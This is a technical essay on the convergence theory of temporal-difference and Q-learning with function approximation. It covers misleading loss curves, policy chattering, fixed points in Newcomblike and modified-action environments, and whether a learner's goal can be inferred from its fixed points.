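These theorems show that semi-gradient learning with off-policy data and function approximation can converge without an objective, but none of them covers DQN as people usually run it. The mean-field proof assumes an infinitely wide network and exact average updates in continuous time. Fellows and colleagues come closest to practice, but they assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, whereas DQN's data distribution changes with its policy. Their contraction condition is also hard to check for a large network. DQN implementations usually add neither noise nor a strong penalty.

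The claim that deep Q-learning rarely diverges completely therefore rests on observation, much of it from games and simulated robots. Experiments support several explanations, including delayed targets, multi-step returns and normalisation, which make divergence less likely but do not rule it out. *Learning to Play* (October 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still states that combining the three members of the triad can cause divergence.

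### What the logged loss measures

Deep Q-learning programs usually report a "loss" during training, which is the frozen-target loss on the current batch or a variant of it. Because the targets and the data change during training, the points on the loss curve are values of different functions, and a falling curve does not necessarily mean progress.

The loss can be zero when the agent has learned nothing useful. In van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, the setting with the best median score earned about 1 point in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that has never scored can fit its data perfectly by estimating every value as zero. The loss rises when the agent finds its first reward, even though it now has something to learn from.

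The loss can also fall within every period while the estimates diverge. In the one-weight example with a target network, suppose w = 10 at the start of a period. The regression lowers the loss from 17.0 to 16.2 by moving w to 10.8. Copying the weights to the target network then raises the loss to 19.8, and the next regression lowers it again. Training looks successful within each period, even though w keeps moving further from its true value of zero.

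A higher loss also does not imply worse estimates. If rewards or transitions are random, the squared TD error stays above zero even when the estimates equal the true values. Ten-step returns are usually noisier than one-step targets and so tend to have a higher loss, but they were associated with better play on Atari.

A lasting rise in the squared TD error can still be a useful warning when the policy and the data stay fixed. In the mean-field paper's experiment on a simplified version of the game *Asterix*, the squared TD error of unregularised TD first fell and then rose, and regularisation prevented most of the later rise. Even under those conditions, a low error would not show that the values were accurate, for the same reasons that a low Bellman residual would not.

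Measures that don't rely on the bootstrapped target are better for tracking progress. The score in separate test episodes shows how well the policy plays, and comparing the value estimates with the discounted returns from those episodes shows whether the estimates are realistic. The largest estimate is also worth logging. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong, whatever the loss is.

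## Do fixed points still exist when the policy changes with the estimates?

Most of the results so far assume a fixed policy. In control, the learner acts on its own estimates, so each update can change the policy and the data as well as the values. Tabular Q-learning still converges to the optimal values, but with function approximation there may be no parameter vector at which the expected update is zero, or several that lead to different policies.

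### Why a table is safe

Q-learning's targets come from the Bellman optimality operator:

(T\*Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Applying T\* to any two tables of action values reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, by the argument an earlier section gave for tables. T\* is therefore a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, the optimal action values Q\*, and applying it repeatedly to any starting table converges to Q\*, as Bertsekas (2011) notes. Repeatedly applying T\* is called value iteration.

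Q-learning moves only part of the way to each target, and it updates some state–action pairs more often than others. If a pair supplies a share d of the data and the largest error in the table is e, a full expected step leaves that pair with an error of at most

(1 − d(1 − γ))e

With γ = ½ and 2% of the data coming from the rarest pair, each such step cuts the largest error by at least 1%. The shares affect how fast the table approaches Q\* but not where it ends up, so they can safely change with the estimates. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses this property to prove convergence for a learner whose policy changes at every step. The largest error serves as a Lyapunov function here, although tabular Q-learning generally has no objective.

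Every state–action pair must keep appearing in the data. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the learner can correct any initial error, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise dies out. The early proofs gave each pair its own step size, based on how often the learner had visited it, and allowed a wide range of exploration policies. Liu and colleagues use one step size for all pairs, α/(t + t₀)ᵖ, where ½ < p ≤ 1 and t₀ is large enough. Their learner acts uniformly at random with probability ε > 0 and otherwise follows a softmax policy, which favours actions with higher estimates but changes smoothly as the estimates change.

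### Chattering

With function approximation, the shares also affect where the estimates settle. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, credit Gordon with first observing in 1996 that Sarsa can switch between policies forever. Gordon called this chattering. The agent followed an ε-greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for a share ε of the time, when it chooses at random.

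In an example from Young and Sutton, an agent starts in state A and goes either left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. Rewards are undiscounted. On the left path, the agent receives −1 on leaving B and 1 on leaving D, for a total of 0. On the right path, it receives −1 on leaving C and 3 on leaving E, for a total of 2. The learner cannot distinguish B from E or C from D, so B and E share the estimate θ₁, and C and D share the estimate θ₂. At A, the agent moves to whichever next state has the higher estimate, so it goes left if θ₁ is larger and right if θ₂ is larger.

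If the agent always goes left, it sees only B and D, whose true values are 0 and 1. The learner fits both exactly with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. But θ₂ is also the estimate for C, so going right looks better. If the agent always goes right, it sees C and E, and the learner arrives at θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 2. The estimate for B is then 3, so going left looks better. Each policy's fixed point lies in the region of parameter space where the agent follows the other policy.

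A TD learner with a step size of 0.1 that starts at θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.6 behaves as follows:

| Episode | Path taken | θ₁ afterwards | θ₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 2 | left | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 3 | left | 0.52 | 0.59 |

In the fourth episode the agent goes right again. Smaller steps do not stop the switching, because the learner stays near the boundary θ₁ = θ₂, where a tiny change reverses the choice. As the step size shrinks, both estimates approach 0.59, and the agent goes right in about 29% of episodes. The weights converge, but the policy keeps switching. The average reward is also 0.59, whereas an agent that chose its path by tossing a coin would average 1.

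The learner chatters in this example because it fits its estimates to the states it visits, and then uses them to evaluate states it rarely visits. Bootstrapping is not the cause, because a learner that uses complete returns also chatters, although it goes right half the time.

### Sarsa stays within a bounded region

Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that the weights in linear Sarsa may oscillate but cannot diverge. While the policy π stays fixed, Sarsa is on-policy TD applied to state–action pairs. Its expected update is −A_π(w − w_π), where w is the weight vector, w_π is the fixed point for that policy, and A_π is positive definite. A finite problem has finitely many greedy policies, so all their fixed points lie within some ball around a point u.

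Changing the policy moves the fixed point that the weights are heading for, but only within this ball. Let p be the smallest value of xᵀA_πx over vectors x of length 1. Then

(w − u)ᵀA_π(w − w_π) ≥ p‖w − w_π‖² − ‖A_π‖ ‖w_π − u‖ ‖w − w_π‖

The first term on the right grows with the square of the distance from u, while the second grows only linearly. When the distance is large enough, the right-hand side is positive for every policy, so the expected update moves the weights closer to u.

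The resulting region can be large. If the agent in the example chooses its path at random in a tenth of episodes, the fixed points of its two policies are about (0.06, 0.90) and (2.89, 1.85). The inequality, applied to θ₁ and θ₂, guarantees only that the weights end up within about 6.3 of the midpoint, although all the true values lie between 0 and 3. Gordon acknowledges that the bound gives little reason to think the estimates are useful, but suggests that a tighter bound may hold when only a few policies are ever greedy after the initial exploration.

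The theorem requires a fixed ε above zero and a policy that changes only between episodes. Step sizes must stay constant within each episode and meet the usual conditions on their sum and the sum of their squares. Under every policy, episodes must end with probability one. The proof also covers the state-value version of the algorithm that the backgammon program TD-Gammon used, but not TD-Gammon's nonlinear network.

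*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) studies a version of Sarsa that projects its weights back into a fixed set whenever they leave it. Its policy must vary continuously with the estimates, but there is no limit on how sharply. The weights converge to a region much smaller than the fixed set, provided the rewards are not too large.

### Smoother exploration restores a fixed point

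According to Young and Sutton, De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration can also oscillate forever. This method repeatedly computes new targets with T\* and fits the weights to them completely. It has no fixed point in the example above if it weights states by how often the current greedy policy visits them.

A fixed point must exist, however, if the policy changes continuously with the estimates. The proof uses Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Meyn describes de Farias and Van Roy's version, which replaces the choice of the best action with a softened one. The theorem requires no condition on step sizes, because it guarantees only that a fixed point exists, not that a learner will reach it.

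In the example, suppose the agent goes right with probability

1/(1 + e^(−κ(θ₂ − θ₁)))

where a larger κ makes it greedier. For every positive κ, the TD learner now has exactly one fixed point. The agent goes right 41% of the time there if κ = 1, and 30% of the time if κ = 20. It still does worse than a coin toss, and becoming greedier makes it worse.

Frequent random actions can also create a fixed point without smoothing. With an ε-greedy policy, this happens in the example once ε exceeds about 0.59. At that fixed point, the agent prefers the left path.

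Another way to stop the chattering is to keep the data fixed. When a learner gives each group of states a single estimate, as in this example, fitting the targets means averaging them within each group. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of targets, so with discounting and fixed weights the combined operation is still a contraction and has one fixed point. But the resulting policy depends on the data. If more than 29% of the episodes in the example's data take the right path, the learner ends up preferring the left one. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy studies such learners and finds that the performance guarantees improve when the weights match the long-run distribution of the resulting policy. With those weights, however, a fixed point may not exist.

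### Several fixed points, or only a bad one

Young and Sutton give two more examples, which differ from the first only in the order of the rewards along each path. The right path always earns 2 in total and the left path always earns 0.

| Rewards on the left path | Rewards on the right path | Estimates after always going left (θ₁, θ₂) | Estimates after always going right (θ₁, θ₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
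| −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Chattering |
| 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Either policy can persist |
| 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always left |

In the second example, the agent's experience gives it no reason to switch, whether it goes left or right, so the starting policy determines which direction the learner keeps. A smooth policy also has at least one fixed point here, and may have more. With κ = 1 there is only one, where the agent goes right 94% of the time. With κ = 5 there are three, including one where the agent goes right less than 1% of the time.

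In the third example, which is the most troubling, the only fixed point is the worst policy available. The agent can represent the better policy and fit the value of every state that policy visits. But once it has done so, E's high value makes B look better than C, so the agent switches to the left path and stays there.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value function at the same time, 30 times each on all three problems. On the first problem, Q-learning oscillated, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of the two paths. On the third problem, every run of every method ended with the inferior policy. Q-learning first favoured the better path, then dropped it as its estimates became more accurate. Q-learning used an ε of 0.05 and a constant step size of 0.05, so convergence theorems that require shrinking steps would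 not apply.

Young and Sutton also trained DQN agents on versions of these problems in which no two states looked the same. With four hidden units, the network learned to perform well on all three. With two, it was too small to represent every value separately, and it oscillated on the first problem. On the second, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but all of them eventually found the better one. On the third, 23 of 30 runs settled on the inferior policy and the other seven oscillated.

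Unlike temporal-difference learning, the policy-gradient method REINFORCE has an objective, which is expected reward. It changes the policy along an estimate of this objective's gradient, computed from complete returns. The best policy it can represent maximises the objective, so that policy is always a fixed point. REINFORCE can get stuck at a local optimum, but with suitably shrinking steps it cannot cycle or be driven away from the best policy. But its estimates are noisier, which is the main reason for using value functions.

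The practical harm from chattering is less clear. Some researchers suspected that it caused the poor scores of approximate dynamic programming in Tetris. In *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, Wagner reports experimental evidence against this explanation and for a different one.

### Linear Q-learning under nearly greedy exploration

Gordon's argument does not carry over to Q-learning, because the maximum in the target may belong to an action that the agent seldom takes. With data from a fixed policy, Q-learning can therefore lack a fixed point even when it has only one weight, w. Suppose all the data come from transitions out of a state with the estimate w into a state whose two actions have the estimates 2w and w/2. The larger of these is 2w if w is positive and w/2 if w is negative. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of r, the expected update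 is

- r + 0.8w if w is zero or positive
- r − 0.55w if w is negative

If r = 1, the update is positive everywhere, so there is no fixed point and w grows without limit. If r = −1, there are two fixed points, one at about −1.8 that attracts nearby weights and one at 1.25 that repels them, so a learner that starts above 1.25 diverges. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) proves that a linear learner with one weight can behave in either way when its exploration doesn't depend on its estimates.

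Nearly greedy exploration rules out both kinds of divergence. If the agent almost always takes the action it rates highest, the maximum in the target is usually the value of the action it will take next. Q-learning is then almost the same as Sarsa and regains most of the protection that on-policy data provides. Meyn used this idea to prove that the projected Bellman equation for linear Q-learning has at least one solution, and that the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound.

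Meyn's result requires the agent to act at random with a small enough probability ε and otherwise follow a softmax policy. When the weight vector is longer than 1, the agent divides its estimates by the vector's length before applying the softmax. Doubling large weights then leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy responds less and less to a weight change of a given size as the weights grow. Meyn's step sizes satisfy the usual conditions that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

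Liu and colleagues add a rate of convergence to a bounded set. They show that the expected update satisfies

wᵀg(w) ≤ −β‖w‖² + C‖w‖

for some positive constants β and C. Outside a sphere of radius C/β, the expected update therefore makes the weights shorter. With step sizes of α/(t + t₀), this gives

E‖wₜ‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

B₃ remains after the influence of the initial weights fades. The theorem also covers step sizes that shrink more slowly, with exponents between ½ and 1. It requires a small enough ε, a greedy enough softmax and a large enough t₀, but no target network, replay buffer, projection or penalty. Unlike Gordon's theorem, it applies when the policy changes at every step. It does not cover ε-greedy policies, because their action probabilities jump when two estimates cross. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)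 gives further convergence results under the same kind of exploration.

Liu and colleagues also ran Q-learning on a version of Baird's counterexample, with ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.1. The weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps.

Weights can stay bounded without converging. Mehta and Meyn prove that, under Meyn's exploration policy, a learner with one weight converges to one of finitely many fixed points. With two weights, the theory does not rule out endless cycling.

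They also show that the learner can settle on a bad solution even when it can represent the optimal action values exactly. Their example has two states, two actions and costs instead of rewards, with γ = 0.75. The learner's two features are the true optimal action-value function and the optimal action-value function for a different set of costs. The two sets of costs are the same for every action that is best according to the second function, so an agent that takes only those actions sees data that fit the second function perfectly.

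In the first state, the second function gives the action it ranks worse an estimated cost of 8.6. The true cost of taking that action once and then returning to the policy is 5.1, which is less than the policy's own cost of 6.6. But the agent almost never takes that action, so the error in the estimate has almost no influence on the weights. The optimal policy's cost from the same state is 2.9.

With ε = 0.001 and a nearly greedy softmax, both solutions attract nearby weights. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from the same starting weights, and roughly half the runs approached each solution. Gradient descent on the Bellman residual also had two solutions in this example, so having an objective function does not remove the problem. With completely random exploration, both methods had only the correct solution, although such exploration can cause divergence in other problems. Since no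 exploration policy is safe in every case, Mehta and Meyn recommend training several times, estimating each resulting policy's performance, and keeping the best one.

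## Can a learner's goal be read from its fixed points?

A learner without an objective function may still have fixed points, where its expected update is zero. One proposal is to attribute to the learner the goal expressed by the conditions that hold at those points. For tabular Q-learning, the condition is the Bellman optimality equation. Only the optimal action values satisfy this equation, so the learner's goal would be to act optimally.

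Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, come close to this view. They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends on the objective its algorithm satisfies in the limit, and some of their "objectives" are sets of equations with nothing to minimise.

### The same rewards, different paths

Cliff walking shows why the proposal is attractive. In this task, described in the first section, Q-learning learns the route along the edge and Sarsa learns a safer one. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row of a grid, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the edge gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The route along the edge takes 13 moves. The agent moves at random a tenth of the time.

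The rewards are the same for both learners, so they cannot explain the difference, but the fixed-point conditions can:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[(1 − ε) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + ε avgₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here avg is the plain average over the available actions. Sarsa's condition includes the agent's random actions, whereas Q-learning's does not contain ε, so its solution describes an agent that never acts at random. In each of the ten cells above the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge at random, which lowers its expected return by 2.5. Over all ten cells the loss is about 25, whereas going one row higher adds only two moves. If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the total expected loss from falls would be about 0.25, and Sarsa would also learn the route along the edge.

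Sarsa's condition is also a Bellman optimality equation, but for an environment in which random moves replace a share ε of the agent's later choices. On the fixed-point account, Q-learning's goal is therefore the best route for an agent that always carries out its choices, and Sarsa's is the best route for an agent that sometimes makes a random move instead. This is more specific than saying that both maximise reward.

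### When executed actions differ from chosen ones

Langlois and Everitt study such slips in general. In their modified-action decision processes, the environment may receive a different action from the one the policy chose. This can happen because motors are worn, a neural network was compressed to fit smaller hardware, or a person overrides the agent's choices. Their analysis also shows which learners adapt to being overridden.

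In an ordinary decision process, the following conditions all pick out the same policies:

- **Reward maximisation:** no other policy has a higher expected return.
- **Bellman optimality:** the action values satisfy Q-learning's equation, and the policy takes the action with the highest value.
- **Policy-value consistency:** the action values are those of the policy itself, and the policy takes the action with the highest value.

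They agree because a policy that is greedy for its own action values is optimal. They stop agreeing when something modifies the agent's actions. Policy-value consistency also becomes ambiguous, because the next action in the target can be either the one the policy chose or the one the agent executed. Langlois and Everitt call these versions "virtual" and "empirical", and define a form of Sarsa for each.

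| Condition | Learner | Accounts for changes to the present action? | Accounts for changes to later actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with higher returns, so anything that affects the return affects the result. Q-learning updates the value of the action that the agent executed, and computes its target as if the best action will follow. The resulting equation does not include the rule that modifies actions, so Q-learning converges to the optimal values for an environment without modifications, as long as every state–action pair keeps appearing in the data.

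Langlois and Everitt tested this on a small grid adapted from work by Leike and colleagues. A bottle of whisky lies between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces 90% of the agent's choices with random moves, most of which lead away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to avoid it.

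In a simplified version, suppose the whisky is worth 5, the goal is worth 50, and an agent that has drunk the whisky reaches the goal half the time. Q-learning values drinking at 5 + 50 = 55 and going round at 50, so it drinks. Empirical Sarsa values drinking at 5 + 25 = 30, so it goes round.

Leike and colleagues had already found this difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suggested it came from learning off-policy rather than on-policy. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it takes the next action in its target from the current policy and still learns to drink.

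Another prediction is that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the program logged the action the policy chose instead of the one the agent executed. The random moves would then become part of how the environment responds to a choice, although the rewards and the physical effects of drinking would be unchanged.

### A condition with no solution

Under empirical policy value, the agent assumes that it will execute whichever present action it picks, but it includes the modifications when it evaluates its future. Langlois and Everitt note that the full condition does not correspond to any well-defined optimisation problem.

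It may also have no solution. Their example has one state with three actions, and γ = 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2 respectively. Action 3 earns 1 and returns to the same state. If the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, the environment executes action 2 instead. Otherwise, it executes the chosen action.

No policy that ever chooses action 2 satisfies the condition, because action 1 is always better than action 2. If the policy mixes actions 1 and 3, or always takes action 1, then action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the policy should always take action 3. But if it does, the next choice of action 3 becomes action 2, and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which makes action 1 better. Therefore, no policy satisfies the condition.

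The whisky task does not have this problem. After the agent drinks the whisky, the noise replaces a fixed share of its choices regardless of its policy, so the condition has the same form as Sarsa's condition for the cliff and has one solution.

Langlois and Everitt also state that whenever empirical Sarsa's condition has a solution, the solution is unique and the algorithm converges to it. This claim is too strong for modifications that depend on the whole policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, each with a button that gives a reward of 1, and noise blocks the button nine times out of ten in whichever room the agent's policy visits less often. Always going left and always going right both satisfy the condition, so the solution is not unique.

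### Environments that respond to the policy

The environment can also depend on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose usual style other drivers know. If it is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often. A test that picked careful or aggressive driving at random each day would miss this effect, because the other drivers would not know that day's style.

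Bell and colleagues study learners in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards and transitions depend on the state, the action and the policy's action probabilities. The learners estimate action values and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

If such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the limit must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. If the limiting policy kept taking a worse action, accurate estimates would eventually rank it lower, and the learner would take it less often. Tabular Q-learning and Sarsa meet the accuracy requirement if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the step sizes are suitable, and the learner keeps trying every action.

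The term "ratifiability" comes from decision theory, where some philosophers hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best once one has made the decision. In a value learner, the policy corresponds to the decision, and the action drawn from it corresponds to the act. Bell and colleagues derive ratifiability from how the learner works, so their result holds whether or not ratifiability is a good standard of rationality.

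### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw from them. The large prize is worth 10 and the small one 5.

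If p is the probability of taking one box, the large prize is present with probability p. The expected rewards are:

| p | Taking one box | Taking both boxes | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever the policy is, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both, which earns 5, even though the best policy is to take one, which earns 10. If a learner changes its policy slowly enough for both estimates to stay accurate, its estimate for taking both boxes is always higher, so it takes both more and more often. Its average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so its reward falls as p does.

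The loss can be much larger. In another example from Bell and colleagues, one action always earns 1 more than the other, but both rewards fall by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of choosing the better action. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. The only ratifiable policy always takes the better action and earns −24, compared with −25 for the worst possible policy.

Policy-gradient learning has the same problem. REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward in an ordinary environment, but in Newcomb's problem it estimates only how the reward changes with the agent's action while the contents of the boxes stay fixed. This gives a slope of −5 with respect to p. The full slope is +5, because raising p also makes the large prize more likely, which adds 10. REINFORCE omits this term, just as TD omits the effect of the parameters on its target, so it too moves towards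 taking both boxes.

Methods that compare whole policies can find the better solution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that calculates the reward of each candidate policy, accounting for how the predictor responds to it. With prizes of 10 and 1, the agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this task.

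### Stable and optimal policies

Research on performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, studies the same gap under different names. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it produces, and a performatively optimal policy as one that gets the most reward once the environment has responded. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is performatively stable and taking one is performatively optimal. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable.

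The usual way to find a stable policy is to repeatedly deploy a policy and replace it with the best response to the resulting environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. Its algorithm instead measures the reward that slightly different policies earn in the environments they produce. It reaches an approximately optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly and a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough compared with that response. A learner using this algorithm could settle on a different policy from one that retrains repeatedly, even if both have the same reward function.

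### When there is nowhere to settle

In Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. It is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

A learner that usually takes the action with the higher estimate cannot follow it. Suppose the learner goes to its preferred city 90% of the time and to the other city 10% of the time. While it prefers Damascus, going there earns 1 on average and going to Aleppo earns 9. The estimate for Aleppo rises, the estimate for Damascus falls, and the preference switches. Then the same happens in reverse.

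With small steps, both estimates approach 1.8, and the learner prefers each city about half the time. Its long-run frequencies match those of the best policy, but it earns only 1.8 per round instead of 5, because Death responds to its current preference. If the learner explores less and less, its average reward approaches zero. The switching between preferences resembles the chattering in the previous section, except that here it occurs even with a table of accurate estimates.

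Smoother policies can help a learner reach a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo earns 5. The only ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably reached it when it became greedier slowly enough during training, but often failed to when it became greedier too fast.

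Even in Newcomb's problem, a learner may never converge. Suppose a learner takes its less preferred option 10% of the time, begins by preferring one box, and updates its estimates in small constant steps. Taking both boxes earns 14 on average at first, so the estimate for both slowly rises until the learner prefers both boxes. The predictor then removes the large prize in most rounds, and that estimate falls quickly. The estimate for one box hardly changes because the learner now seldom updates it, so the learner returns to preferring one box. In the long run, it prefers one box about 83% of the time and earns about 8.8 per round. The theorem still holds because this policy never converges, but the theorem does not imply that every value learner ends up earning 5.

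### Objections to the fixed-point account

Knowing a learner's fixed points may not be enough to predict which one it will reach. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which an agent and its opponent each choose *a* or *b*, and the opponent uses the same policy as the agent. The agent earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time. A learner with accurate estimates moves away from the mixed policy, towards *a* if it starts out choosing *a* more than a third of the time and towards *b* if it starts out choosing it less. Its starting policy determines whether it ends up earning 2 or 1.

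Sometimes the only fixed point repels the learner. Bell and colleagues prove that in what they call the Repellor Problem, a broad class of softmax learners almost surely never converges to any policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem chooses three actions equally often. Near this policy, taking an action more often raises its reward, so the learner takes it even more often.

The account must include stability for another reason. Reversing every update doesn't move the fixed points, as an earlier section noted for TD, so if we used only the fixed-point conditions, we would ascribe the same goal to a learner and to one that makes the opposite updates.

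Fixed points can also depend on the features and the data. When states share estimates, as an earlier section showed, changing how often each state appears changes the TD fixed point and can change which action looks best. The solution to an ordinary regression also depends on the features and the data. A straight line fitted to y = x² by least squares has a slope of 1 if the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 10 if they lie evenly between 0 and 10. Least squares still has an objective, so this dependence doesn't show that a learner lacks one.

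The comparison with regression helps separate general problems from those that matter more here:

| Problem | Example in value learning | Can it happen in regression on fixed data? |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed point | Empirical policy value with three actions | No, if the loss is smooth and rises without limit in every direction |
| Only a repelling fixed point | Repellor Problem | No, under the same condition |
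| Several attracting fixed points | Choosing *a* or *b* | Yes, for example with neural networks |
| Dependence on features and data | TD with shared estimates | Yes |

Regression also has a loss that ranks any two fits to the same data, whether or not training converges to either one. The TD fixed-point condition provides no such ranking. When states share parameters, it means only that the features can no longer predict the TD errors, which is hard to describe as a goal. A learner that only predicts values also has a fixed point, even though it doesn't choose any actions.

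### A test based on changed consequences

Many things come to rest without having goals, so the account needs a way to exclude them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if customers became more sensitive to price.

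This test suggests that the proposal would be better if it read a learner's goal from the fixed-point condition instead of a single fixed point. A single fixed point shows what the learner does in one environment, while the condition applies to many environments and so shows how the learner's policy would change if the environment changed. Reward maximisation, Bellman optimality and policy-value consistency look like one goal in ordinary decision processes because they always agree there, so they can be distinguished only in other environments.

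The choice of condition matters for the causal diagrams that Kenton and colleagues use to represent goals. In their model of Langlois and Everitt's setting, an arrow leads from the action-modifying rule to the agent's policy, because an optimal policy would take that rule into account. The arrow would be right for evolution strategies but wrong for Q-learning, whose fixed point stays the same when the rule changes.

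Kenton and colleagues' model of an actor-critic learner raises a similar issue. The actor's goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic's goal is to minimise the squared difference between its rating and the reward. This works for their one-step problem, where the critic's target is an actual reward. In a longer problem with a TD critic, the target would include the critic's own estimates, and the squared error would no longer describe its update. They also show that one can treat the actor and the critic as a single agent whose goal is reward, so the goal one finds depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary.

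By this test, most trained policies are not agents, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. The agent is the policy together with the process that trains it. Similarly, fixed points describe where training leads but not what goals a trained network might have.

### What a fixed point predicts

A reward function ranks policies, so it can show that taking one box is better than taking both, but it does not predict which policy a particular learner will adopt. A fixed-point condition can predict this when the fixed point exists and attracts the learner.

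The most useful predictions are about changes that leave the reward function alone. Reducing random exploration should move Sarsa's route closer to the cliff but leave Q-learning's route unchanged. Strengthening the whisky's effects should increase empirical Sarsa's tendency to avoid it and have no effect on Q-learning, unless the program logs chosen actions instead of executed ones. If Newcomb's predictor becomes inaccurate enough, a method that compares whole policies should take both boxes, whereas a value learner with accurate estimates would take both however accurate the predictor is.

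Exploration can also determine which fixed points are possible. If a learner stops trying an action, its estimate for that action may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that the actions it still takes must then be equally good under its policy, but the actions it has abandoned could be better. A learner that stops trying both boxes early enough can therefore keep taking one box and earning 10. It has the same reward function as a learner that keeps exploring and settles at 5.

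Similar differences could arise with self-driving cars. Suppose two companies use the same reward function, which favors quick and safe trips. One trains a value learner among drivers who know the car's usual style. The other tries several driving styles, each for long enough that people adjust to it, and keeps the one with the best results. If people take advantage of cars they know to be careful, the value learner may still settle on careful driving, because it is the better choice on any given trip. The other company may find that a slightly more assertive style works better overall. Someone who knew only the reward function would expect both companies to end up with the same kind of car.

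## Does the lack of an objective mean that a TD-trained system has no goal?

A learner's fixed points help predict which policy training will produce, but people also want to know what that policy is trying to achieve. They often guess from the loss L, reasoning that because training descended L, the trained system is trying to reduce it.

This argument's first premise is false for TD learning, because the update does not in general descend any objective L. But that does not show that the argument's conclusion is false, still less that a TD-trained system has no goal.

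### From the loss to the goal

The argument is weak even when there is a loss. As the first section noted, Monte Carlo and TD learning can give two delivery robots the same action values and therefore the same behaviour. Because the robots' environment is deterministic, a residual-gradient learner with a table and data on every action would also learn those values. If a robot's goal came from its loss, the Monte Carlo robot would have one goal, the residual-gradient robot another and the TD robot none, even though all three behave the same way.

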